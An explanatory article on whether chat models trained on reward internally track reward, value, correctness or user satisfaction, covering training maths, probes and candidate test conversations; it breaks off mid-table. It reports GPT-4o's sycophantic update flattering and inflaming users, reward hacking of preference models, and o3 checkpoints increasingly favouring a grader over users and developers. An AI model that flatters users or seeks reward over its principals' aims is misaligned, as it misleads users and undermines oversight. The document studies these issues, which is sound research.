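# Internal representations of reward and user satisfaction in chat models trained on reward

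## How chat models are trained on scores

Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are large language models that developers have trained to hold conversations. In part of that training, the model writes a reply, a *grader* gives the reply a numerical score called the *reward*, and a training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The grader can be a program that checks the answer, another neural network, or a person clicking a thumbs-up button.

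Interpretability researchers ask whether a model trained on scores also learns to compute a running estimate of how well the conversation is going. Such an estimate could track the reward, the user's satisfaction, the correctness of the answer, or just how cheerful or gloomy the text sounds. These are often correlated, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how scores are used in training.

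### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) classes this as self-supervised learning because the correct answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to label it. The result is a *base model*, which can continue an angry forum thread as readily as a textbook but does not reliably answer questions.

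OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained after pretraining. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. At this stage, the model learns to imitate examples, and no scores are involved. During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes responses to a prompt. OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

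In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the chat model is the *policy*, written π: a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, given the conversation so far. The update has the same basic shape in nearly every algorithm that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(token | context)

The first factor, A, is the *advantage*, a single number for how much better or worse the reply scored than expected. The second factor is the direction to move the weights to make this token more likely in this context. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. If the advantage is zero, the reply has no effect on the weights.

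### Where the score comes from

Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Which is better? No program can check that, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict what people would choose. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick one. The standard formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns the scores of replies A and B into a probability:

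P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for reply A, and σ, the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.13 when the chosen reply scores two points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores two points lower.

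Only the difference between the scores matters, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The constant could even vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss, because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore means little on its own, which complicates attempts to find "the reward" as a quantity inside a chat model. Yet once the reward model has learned from pairs, developers use it to score each new reply separately.

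Preference models of this kind dominated early chat training but no longer do. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic checks, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running unit tests on code, as the current standard. Training can run much longer against such checks than against preference models, because the model being trained learns to exploit a preference model's biases. For open-ended tasks, many developers now have another language model judge each reply against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Baldo and colleagues still see a place for preference models in work like counselling and fiction, because a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include.

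A single reward can also mix several of these sources. Baldo and colleagues' method starts with the reward model's score and subtracts 0.5 for each bad habit that a language-model judge detects in the reply. OpenAI says it considers several factors when choosing and weighting its signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published behaviour guidelines and whether users like the answer.

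Graders also differ in how much of a conversation they score at once. In the counselling experiments of Baldo and colleagues, the policy receives a conversation with a patient and writes only the next reply, which a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences then scores. A reply can therefore earn a high reward even when the conversation is going badly. *MUSIC*, a 2025 paper on reward models for longer dialogues, identifies a related gap in standard preference datasets, which usually contrast two versions of the final turn alone. To address this, it constructs pairs of conversations that differ over several turns.

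Other projects score the whole exchange. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) uses a conversation's final outcome as the only reward and applies the resulting advantage to every token of every earlier turn. *SocialRL* (2026) includes a grader that scores each turn. A language model writes two to four pass-or-fail questions for each of six dimensions, one of which is how well the reply handles the other person's emotions and dignity, and marks the reply against them. Unlike a policy trained on unit tests, one trained with that grader is rewarded partly for something close to the other party's contentment.

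### The penalty for drifting

A policy that chases the score without limit can end up far from sensible language. The usual safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The objective becomes:

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β × (log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the policy's reply, E is the average over prompts and replies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's replies, the bracketed difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the policy gives a reply a log-probability of −35, the reference model gives it −40, and β = 0.04, the penalty lowers the reply's reward by 0.04 × 5 = 0.2.

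*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of training on maths and code, uses the same weight but adds the penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Plenty of recent work omits the penalty. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) turns it off when training on rubrics, and Lambert reports that many adaptations of the method for reasoning models also leave it out. Two chat models trained with reinforcement learning may therefore differ greatly in how strongly training kept them close to their starting points.

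### Reward model, value network and policy

There is a third network that readers often confuse with the reward model. The *value* of a point in a conversation is the reward to expect from there onward if the policy continues as it usually does:

V(s) = E[ r_t + r_(t+1) + … | s ]

The state s is the text so far. (Textbooks add a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, but according to Lambert, virtually everyone who trains chat models on human feedback sets it to 1.) Since the grader usually gives a score only at the end of a reply, every term but the last is zero, and V(s) is the expected final score.

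Suppose a policy answers a maths question correctly six times in ten, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Before the reply begins, the value is 0.6. Halfway through, the reply drops a minus sign, and the policy recovers from that mistake only one time in ten, so the value falls to 0.1. The *prediction error* for that step is the reward received plus the new value minus the old one: 0 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. This negative error occurs at the step where the mistake is made, long before the grader scores the reply.

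Some algorithms train a *value network* to estimate V. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the family of methods widely associated with the first ChatGPT, this network is an additional copy of the language model that outputs a number at every token. Training fits these numbers to the rewards that the policy's replies later received. The policy update then uses these numbers to calculate which tokens did better or worse than expected.

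| Network | What it outputs | What its training aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | One score for a finished reply | Matching human or AI judgements of which reply is better |
| Value network | An expected score at every token | Matching the rewards that the current policy's replies receive |
| Chat model (policy) | A probability for each possible next token | Producing replies that score well |

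An outcome reward model, a less common type, predicts at every token whether the finished answer will be correct, which closely resembles a value estimate. Lambert distinguishes the two by the source of their training targets. An outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, while a value network learns from whatever the policy is producing at that stage of training. Lambert also warns that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral principle in discussions of AI alignment, and that papers do not always specify which meaning applies.

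Most current algorithms do without a value network. In Lambert's comparison only PPO requires one. The others are REINFORCE, its leave-one-out variant RLOO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and two of GRPO's relatives, GSPO and CISPO. GRPO replaces the learned estimate with a comparison among several replies to the same prompt:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

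*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* samples eight replies per prompt. If two are right and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right reply gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero.

GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, including the correct opening steps of a solution that later goes wrong. The group's mean score is a crude estimate of value, but only before the reply begins. GRPO has no component that estimates value partway through a reply, so a running estimate inside a GRPO-trained chat model would have no counterpart in its training setup.

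Whichever algorithm is used, the chat model normally never receives its score as input. The reward comes after the reply is finished and acts only as a multiplier on the weight update. The conversation may still contain evidence about the score, such as a user's thanks or the output of a failed test. It is debated whether this kind of training should be expected to produce an estimate of the score inside the model anyway.

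### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

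Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it can favour agreeable replies.

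This is a diagnosis after the fact, and OpenAI did not report a run that removed only the thumbs data. The update also changed memory and added fresher training data, and each of these changes had looked beneficial when tested individually. The thumbs data is a plausible cause, but probably one of several.

Before release, automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A click records approval of one reply at one moment, so approval rates can rise even while the model is serving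 people badly.

The episode shows why the choice of model matters when researchers look for these internal representations. When users' approval is part of the reward, an internal signal that tracks the reward will look much like one that tracks the user's satisfaction. The two are easier to separate in a model trained mainly on whether its answers are correct, because a correct answer can disappoint the user and still receive the full reward.

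### Reading and changing what the model computes

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes as it reads or writes text. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every token. At each token, each layer of a large model produces a list of activations, typically thousands long, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A *feature* is a pattern in a model's activations that varies with some property of the text or situation, such as the language of a passage or the politeness of a request. The pattern is usually a direction in activation space, and the further the activations lie along it, the more of the property is present.

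A *probe* is a small predictor that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations. The researcher fits the probe to activations from many texts whose property is already known, without changing the model. The most common kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant.

A model with only three activations might have a probe for "this answer is correct" with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and constant −0.5. If one reply produces the activations (2, −1, 0.5), the probe computes 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, which the sigmoid turns into a 65% chance that the answer is correct. A second reply with activations (−1, 2, 1) gives −0.8 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −1.1, or 25%.

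The last step of a typical reward model uses nearly the same arithmetic, applying a linear layer to the network's final internal state. But training a reward model usually changes the earlier layers too, so a good reward model is no evidence that the original chat model already contained the information.

A *sparse autoencoder* can find features that researchers did not think to look for, which a probe cannot do. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few of them, for instance 3.1 times feature 512 plus 0.8 times feature 9,044. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongly active and label it with what they think it might represent, though these interpretations can be wrong.

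Neither tool shows that the model uses what the tool finds, so researchers also intervene. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding twice the probe's weights to the second reply's activations raises the probe's reading from 25% to 66%. Researchers then look at whether the model writes differently, perhaps by no longer correcting itself.

*Ablation* removes or zeroes part of the activations. Removing the component along the probe's direction leaves only the probe's constant, so the probe outputs 38% for every text, right or wrong. If the model still catches its mistakes as often as before, it was probably not using that direction to catch them.

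## Reasons to expect an internal estimate of success, and reasons to doubt it

A chat model can learn habits that earn high rewards without estimating its score or having any activations that track how a conversation is going. Researchers still have several arguments for expecting such an estimate, which start from different premises and predict different features. A feature learned from human text would track people's moods and exist before any reward training, while a feature learned from the grader would track the score and appear only during that training.

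### What predicting text already requires

A base model reading a customer helpline log can predict the next message better if it can tell whether the customer is pleased, because that largely determines whether the message is "Perfect, thanks" or "Let me speak to your manager". In a simple example, half the customers are pleased. Pleased customers send thanks 80% of the time, and the others do so 10% of the time. A model that cannot tell the two groups apart does best by always giving thanks a probability of 45%. Its average loss (minus the log of the probability it gave to whatever came next) is 0.69. A model that can tell them apart can reduce this to 0.41. Pretraining pushes the weights towards the lower loss, with no grader involved.

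Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make this argument at the start of *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, also using a frustrated and a satisfied customer as the example. They add that developers later train the model to play an assistant but cannot specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people. The mechanisms it first used to predict people could then guide the assistant's own replies.

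Mood helps to predict text, and Sofroniew and colleagues have evidence that a network learns a general feature for it instead of a long list of telltale words. They had a language model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all of them, which left one direction per emotion. The model's activations along these directions shifted when the researchers changed only the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller for back pain. The wording is nearly identical for a safe dose and a dangerous one, so a list of telltale words cannot explain the shift.

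The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 after its later training, so their results can't establish whether the directions came from pretraining. That can be checked in base models, where some experiments have found an axis of success before any reward training.

Another reason to doubt that the model keeps a *running* estimate is that the emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at the current token. Sofroniew and colleagues report that these directions do not, by themselves, keep a lasting record of any one person's state, including the assistant's. If a contented user asks for help with a furious letter, the readings during the letter would presumably reflect the fury. The model can still recover the user's mood through attention, which lets it draw on its activations at earlier tokens. But it may compute the estimate only when a prediction requires it, and a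 probe at an arbitrary token could miss it.

The pretraining argument also doesn't establish which quantity the model would track. Human text includes comments from delighted customers, but also marked exams and forum answers with corrections, so tracking either satisfaction or correctness lowers the loss. Pretraining gives much less reason to track the score of a particular reward model, because that reward model did not exist when people wrote the text.

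### A model of the user and a model of itself

*The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a conversation with ChatGPT in Portuguese, where a speaker usually has to choose a grammatical gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT used masculine forms, even while helping the user pick clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when the user mentioned wearing a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guess that a gender feature inside the network changed value at that moment.

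Cases like this lead them to a broader conjecture that a chatbot holds an internal model of the person it is talking to, which they call the User Model, and another of itself, the System Model. They want chat interfaces to display both, much as a car displays its fuel level.

The User Model might include judgements as well as facts. In a widely reported exchange, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user "You have not been a good user" and then said "I have been a good Bing". Viégas and Wattenberg conjecture that the first remark reflects some judgement inside the network about the user, and that the second reflects a model of the system itself.

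If they are right, researchers should look for at least two estimates, and neither of them is user satisfaction. A judgement of the user concerns how the person has behaved, whereas satisfaction is how content the person is with the conversation. The chatbot's judgement of itself can also differ from the user's satisfaction. In the Bing exchange, the chatbot rated itself well while the conversation was plainly going badly, so a feature behind "I have been a good Bing" would have had a high value when the user was probably unhappy.

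Viégas and Wattenberg describe their argument as tentative and untested, and say they had found no specific evidence of either model in any large system. Their support was indirect. Researchers who look for interpretable features in neural networks often find them. For example, a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello had learned an implicit representation of the board.

They also concede that the switch to feminine forms is unsurprising in itself. Even a giant Markov chain, a program that picks each word from statistics about the words before it, might make that switch. A similar doubt applies to Bing's remarks. The internet is full of self-righteous people, and a model continuing a quarrel in their style could write both sentences without storing a judgment of anyone.

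Two years later, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) restated the conjecture in *Dashboards for AI*, with better evidence that it could be tested. By then researchers had found many features in language models and used some of them to steer output in predictable ways, and work from the pair's own lab suggested that a chatbot dashboard might be practical. The judgements were still hypothetical, and the article recommends highlighting a feature for negative judgements of the user if someone can find one.

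### What a good policy has to know

Reinforcement learning theory offers a quite different argument, and this one concerns the reward itself. Let Q(s, a) be the reward to expect if the model gives reply a in situation s. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the policy earns its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and a temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. The best possible policy then satisfies:

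log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ, where V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / τ)

The sum is over all available replies. Here V(s) is a "soft" value, a little higher than the ordinary value because it includes the bonus.

The formula for the policy contains both Q and V, but this doesn't prove that a good policy must compute them. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses the formula to motivate a search for "value neurons", individual activations that predict whether an answer will turn out correct, but offers it as an intuition and states that it is not a rigorous proof. The formula describes the soft value of an ideal policy, whereas value neurons are meant to predict the current model's chance of success.

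An example with τ = 0.1 shows a bigger gap. Suppose a model can give answer A or answer B, and in some situations can also ask the user for clarification.

| Expected reward for A, B and asking | Chooses A | Chooses B | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, asking unavailable | 73% | 27% | – |
| 0.2, 0.1, asking unavailable | 73% | 27% | – |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 | 5% | 2% | 94% |

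The model is likely to succeed in one of the top two rows and likely to fail in the other, but it behaves identically in both. The soft value is 0.93 when success is likely and 0.23 when failure is likely. Both answers are also worth exactly 0.7 less when failure is likely, so subtracting the soft value cancels the difference. To produce these probabilities, the policy needs to represent only that A is 0.1 better than B. In the formula, V just makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Any* policy satisfies the identity for some choice of Q, because if Q is τ log π plus any constant, V equals that constant.

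The same thing happens with the KL penalty, under which the ideal policy satisfies:

log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) = (r(x, y) − V(x)) / β

With the earlier figures (log-probabilities of −35 and −40, and β = 0.04), the reply's reward must be 0.2 above the value of the prompt. The reward could be 0.9 and the value 0.7, or the reward 0.3 and the value 0.1, and we can't tell which by comparing the two probabilities.

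The usual training signal does not provide an absolute level of reward. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, and reward models trained on pairwise comparisons produce scores with no fixed zero point.

Once the policy can ask for clarification, it has to distinguish situations where the answers are good from those where they are bad, because asking is worth 0.5 in both. It asks 1% of the time when the answers are good and 94% of the time when they are bad. Choices such as hedging, retrying or stopping can also require this distinction.

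Even so, the policy may need only a crude estimate. If the answers were worth 1.0 and 0.9 instead of 0.9 and 0.8, the share of clarifying questions would drop from 1.3% to 0.5%, which would hardly change the average score. Precision matters near the point where the model switches from answering to asking. With answers worth 0.5 and 0.4, it should ask 42% of the time. A signal that separates "probably good enough" from "probably not" would be enough in most of these cases, even if it didn't predict the reward on a smooth scale.

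The result also depends on the value of asking staying fixed while the value of the answers changes. If asking were worth 0.7 in the good situation and 0 in the bad one, the policy would ask 9% of the time in both, and the level would again have no effect on how often it asks. If the grader gives no reward for a clarifying question, guessing can never score worse than asking, which removes most of the reason to learn when to ask.

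Long solutions give a stronger reason to expect a running estimate. In the earlier example, a dropped minus sign cuts a model's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1. If starting over restores the chance to 0.6, the ideal policy at τ = 0.1 starts over 99% of the time. If the work so far is sound and carrying on has a 0.9 chance of success, the policy starts over only 5% of the time. A model that writes pages of reasoning before it answers faces this decision repeatedly, while one that always replies in a short paragraph rarely does.

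However, the model could learn to start over in response to specific triggers, such as a length that comes out negative or a test that prints an error message. Enough of these triggers could make a general estimate of success unnecessary.

### When the value network shares layers with the policy

Instead of giving PPO a separate value network, some implementations save memory by attaching a small value head to the chat model itself. The head predicts the reward at each token from the activations of the final layer, and it trains together with the policy on a combined loss:

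loss = policy loss + c × (predicted reward − received reward)²

The constant c sets the weight of the prediction error in training. If the head outputs 0.6 partway through a reply that later receives a reward of 0, the squared error is 0.36. Training then adjusts the head and the layers below it so that similar activations produce a lower prediction next time. The head is typically a single linear layer, so it can predict well only if the final shared layer represents expected reward as a direction, which is what a linear probe tests for.

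This argument does not depend on guesses about what a policy might find useful, but it applies to few models. The algorithm has to train a value network (GRPO does not), the network has to share layers with the policy, and the developers must not block the correction before it reaches those layers. If the value network is a separate copy, the estimate may exist only in that network, which the developers set aside after training. Developers of commercial chat models seldom publish such details, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the argument applies.

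An estimate that arises this way may also have no effect on the replies, because the layer that turns activations into token probabilities could ignore the direction the head uses. A clean test would be to train the same base model twice, once with shared layers and once with separate networks, and compare the probe results and the effects of ablation.

### Reward as a shaper of habits

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target in methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, where reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Suppose a person trains an agent to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. As it tidies, the agent runs computations for spotting rubbish, grabbing it and heading for the bin, and the update strengthens those. It strengthens a computation about the button only if that computation was already active and contributed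 to the behaviour.

Turner argues that when training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a real example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

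These arguments are weaker evidence against an internal estimate of success than they may seem. Turner's argument is about agents that *pursue* reward, meaning they would rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without the reward. A model could represent its chances of success without pursuing reward in that sense. A computation that detects an error in a derivation and triggers a retry will tend to lead to reward, so the update will strengthen it like any other useful habit.

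Turner's argument weakens the inference from "reward shaped this model" to "this model represents reward". On this account, the model is more likely to represent features of the task, such as whether the code runs or whether the user has stopped complaining. These features would correlate with reward in training but diverge from it elsewhere.

Chat models also differ from the agents Turner first had in mind. An agent that starts from random weights has no computations about graders for reinforcement learning to strengthen, but a base model may have some, because its pretraining text covers reinforcement learning, exam marking and unit tests. In a 2025 note, Turner acknowledged having missed that pretraining would make reward-related thoughts possible early in reinforcement learning, conceded that training on human feedback may well reinforce them, and called the question empirical.

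According to *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to try first, and the reward does not fully determine the model's cognition. Two chat models could therefore train on the same rewards and reach the same scores but differ in whether they estimate success internally.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* replies to Turner by comparing the habit account with its rivals. Some people expect powerful AIs to pursue reward for its own sake, some expect a patchwork of context-dependent habits, and some expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. The justification for all three views is that an AI with any of these motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Good performance in training therefore cannot settle which account is correct.

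### Whether varied training favours a general strategy

In the extreme version of the habit account, a model has memorised a good action for every training task. *Physics of RL* accepts that such a model could earn full reward without representing reward at all, and asks when training would produce something else. In the essay's toy model, a reply comes either from reasoning about what the grader wants and acting on it (the reward-seeking route) or from applying a skill specific to the task (the local route). Each route improves with practice, and training makes the more successful one more common.

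A simple calculation shows how the spread of reward-seeking depends on how soon local skill catches up. Suppose the model reasons about the grader in 1% of replies, and these succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of reply in proportion to its success rate, the odds of reward-seeking grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and it takes over half of all replies after about 25 rounds. But if local skill reaches the same success rate after 10 rounds, the growth stops with reward-seeking at about 6% of replies.

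The variety of training environments matters because some skills transfer between them. Practice at working out what a grader rewards in coding tasks may also help in maths tasks, while a trick for one kind of puzzle may help nowhere else. As the number of environments rises, the general skill gets practice in all of them. In the toy model, reward-seeking becomes dominant only above a threshold number of environments. The threshold is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

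The toy model relies on some strong assumptions. One is that getting better at a task directly does not improve the reward-seeking route, which the essay calls probably unrealistic. The prediction for varied environments also requires reward-seeking to have an advantage in skill on average and to transfer at least as well as the local skills.

A commenter objected that the model ignores the difficulty of learning a skill. If reward-seeking only supplements the local skill in each task, developing the local skill further would be more effective. The commenter also observed that many general skills, such as arithmetic, are not reward-seeking. Checking one's work and judging whether an answer is likely to be right are also general skills of this kind. If training on varied tasks favours skills that transfer between them, it could produce a general estimate of correctness in a model that never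 reasons about its grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) formalises this line of thought as Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework developed by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the team has tested it across training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

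If this holds, a chat model trained on maths, code, advice and conversation together is more likely to seek reward than a model trained on maths alone. However, the framework is about how often a trait occurs, so a rise in reward-seeking would not show how the model carries it out. The model might compute an expected score at every token, or it might occasionally write out a question about what the grader wants and never compute an expected score.

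A general strategy could also aim at something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find AIs with certain related motivations about as plausible, or more so. An investigator reading activations therefore has more quantities to consider that a promising feature might track.

The direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions favored the grader's preference more. Task-specific habits would not obviously explain this, because the grader's supposed preferences were new to the model.

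vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training on automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear. Variety of training is one possible reason, but o3 and Olmo 3 differ in so many other ways that the comparison cannot single it out.

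## Deciding which quantity to look for

Suppose a researcher finds a direction along which a chat model's activations are high when conversations go well and low when they go badly. The researcher can't yet call this a reward feature or a satisfaction feature, because at least eight quantities tend to rise and fall together in ordinary chats.

| Quantity | Definition | How to get a label |
|---|---|---|
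| Grader's score | The reward the grader gives this reply | Run the grader |
| Value | The average score of all the ways the model might continue from here | Sample many continuations and average their scores |
| Prediction error | Any reward just received, plus the change in value | Subtract successive estimates of value |
| User satisfaction | How content this person is with the conversation | Ask the person |
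| Correctness | Whether the answer is true, or the code works | Use an answer key or a test |
| Confidence | The probability the model gives to its own answer being right | Use token probabilities, or ask the model |
| Valence of the text | How positive or negative the passage is | Ask readers to rate it |
| Liking for the task | How readily the model picks this task over others | Offer the model tasks in pairs |

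### Conversations that separate the candidates

The grader scores one finished reply, while value is the average score over the replies the model could still write. Suppose a model gets a maths question right six times in ten, and a correct reply scores 1 and an incorrect one 0. The value before the reply is then 0.6, even if the reply turns out to be correct and scores 1. Score and value are equal by the last token, unless the grader is random, so researchers can tell them apart only at earlier tokens.

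Value and prediction error differ most on easy questions. When a user asks for 7 + 5, the value stays near 1 throughout and the prediction error stays near 0. In a hard proof, finding the key step might raise the value from 0.1 to 0.5, which is a large prediction error, but the value is still only about half what it was for 7 + 5. To label such steps, Xu and colleagues split solutions into paragraphs, had the model finish each solution several times from every paragraph break, and used the share of correct endings as the value at that point. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so value in their experiments is the chance of being correct.

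The score can differ from correctness when the grader can be fooled. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that calls a user brilliant and agrees with their belief that 18 − 12 = 5. An automatic check would give this reply 0, but a reward model might not. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions that five reward models had judged correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. All five then preferred the wrong answer more than 24% of the time. Reward models can also score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one, according to research that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews.

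When a model correctly refuses a request, such as one for a convincing phishing email, a safety grader may give it full marks while the user leaves annoyed. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions of the response styles it compared. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked for the same effect in chat logs by comparing nearly identical prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Refusals reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates.

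Staying in the conversation is a poor label for satisfaction, though. Kireyev's one positive estimate (too uncertain to distinguish from zero) seems to come from dissatisfied users who stayed to keep retrying the refused request.

Asking people directly avoids that problem. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model several sets of instructions and had about 400 people use it to discuss policy or improve emails. When told to put accuracy above agreement, the model was right 81.9% of the time on a benchmark that pressed it to change its answers, compared with 59.6% without the instruction. But participants rated the more accurate version less satisfying. The accuracy figures come from the benchmark, not the participants' conversations, so the study shows that one version of an assistant can be more accurate but less satisfying than another. It doesn't show that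 people were dissatisfied with particular correct answers.

Satisfaction also differs from the valence of the text. A cheerful user might write "Ha, same error again! You're a star for trying." The message is positive, but the problem is unsolved. Someone who has received a good eulogy for their father may be very satisfied with a conversation that is sad throughout. Valence is a serious rival explanation because models represent it prominently. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main axis of variation among their emotion directions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

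Confidence is easy to mistake for correctness. In an example from *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026), the model answers that 14 × 14 = 197, then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86 when asked whether this is correct. Confidence also differs from value. A model that always gets the same trick question wrong can be 90% confident every time, even though the value of that question is 0.

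Even "confidence" needs a narrower definition. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares the confidence that models state in words with the confidence implied by their token probabilities. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities, once calibrated, were more closely tied to correctness. A probe trained on one kind of confidence may therefore miss the other.

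The model's liking for a task has nothing to do with whether it succeeds. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* offered Gemma-3-27B pairs from a set of 10,000 tasks and fitted a utility μ to each task, so that:

P(model picks A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability. Gemma strongly preferred maths and fiction, so a competition problem that is too hard for it could have a high utility and a value near 0. Formatting a list as a table could have a high value and a low utility, because the model almost always succeeds at the task but may not prefer it. When Sofroniew and colleagues ranked 64 activities by Claude's choices, formatting data scored 1374, between helping to defraud elderly people (583) and being trusted with something important (2465).

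### A test set with eight kinds of conversation

Testing every combination of the eight quantities, each at a high and a low level, would take 256 kinds of conversation. Correctness, satisfaction and the reward-model score are a sensible place to start, since a "success feature" could plausibly represent any of them and testing every combination of these three takes only eight kinds of conversation.

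One scenario can supply them all. A user's train leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at 16:25. The user asks whether they will catch a bus that leaves at 16:20 in some versions and at 16:30 in others. Confident wording is meant to earn a high score and hedged wording a low one.

| Cell | Bus | Model's reply | Correctness feature | Satisfaction feature | Reward feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
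| 1 | 16:30 | Arrives 16:25, catches it (confident) | High | High | High |
| 2 | 16:30 | Arrives 16:25, catches it (hedged) | High | High | Low |
| 3 | 16:20 | Arrives 16:25, misses it (confident) | High | Low | High |
| 4 | 16:20 | Arrives 16:25, misses it (hedged) | High | Low | Low |
| 5 | 16:20 | Arrives 16:15, catches it (confident) | Low | High | High |
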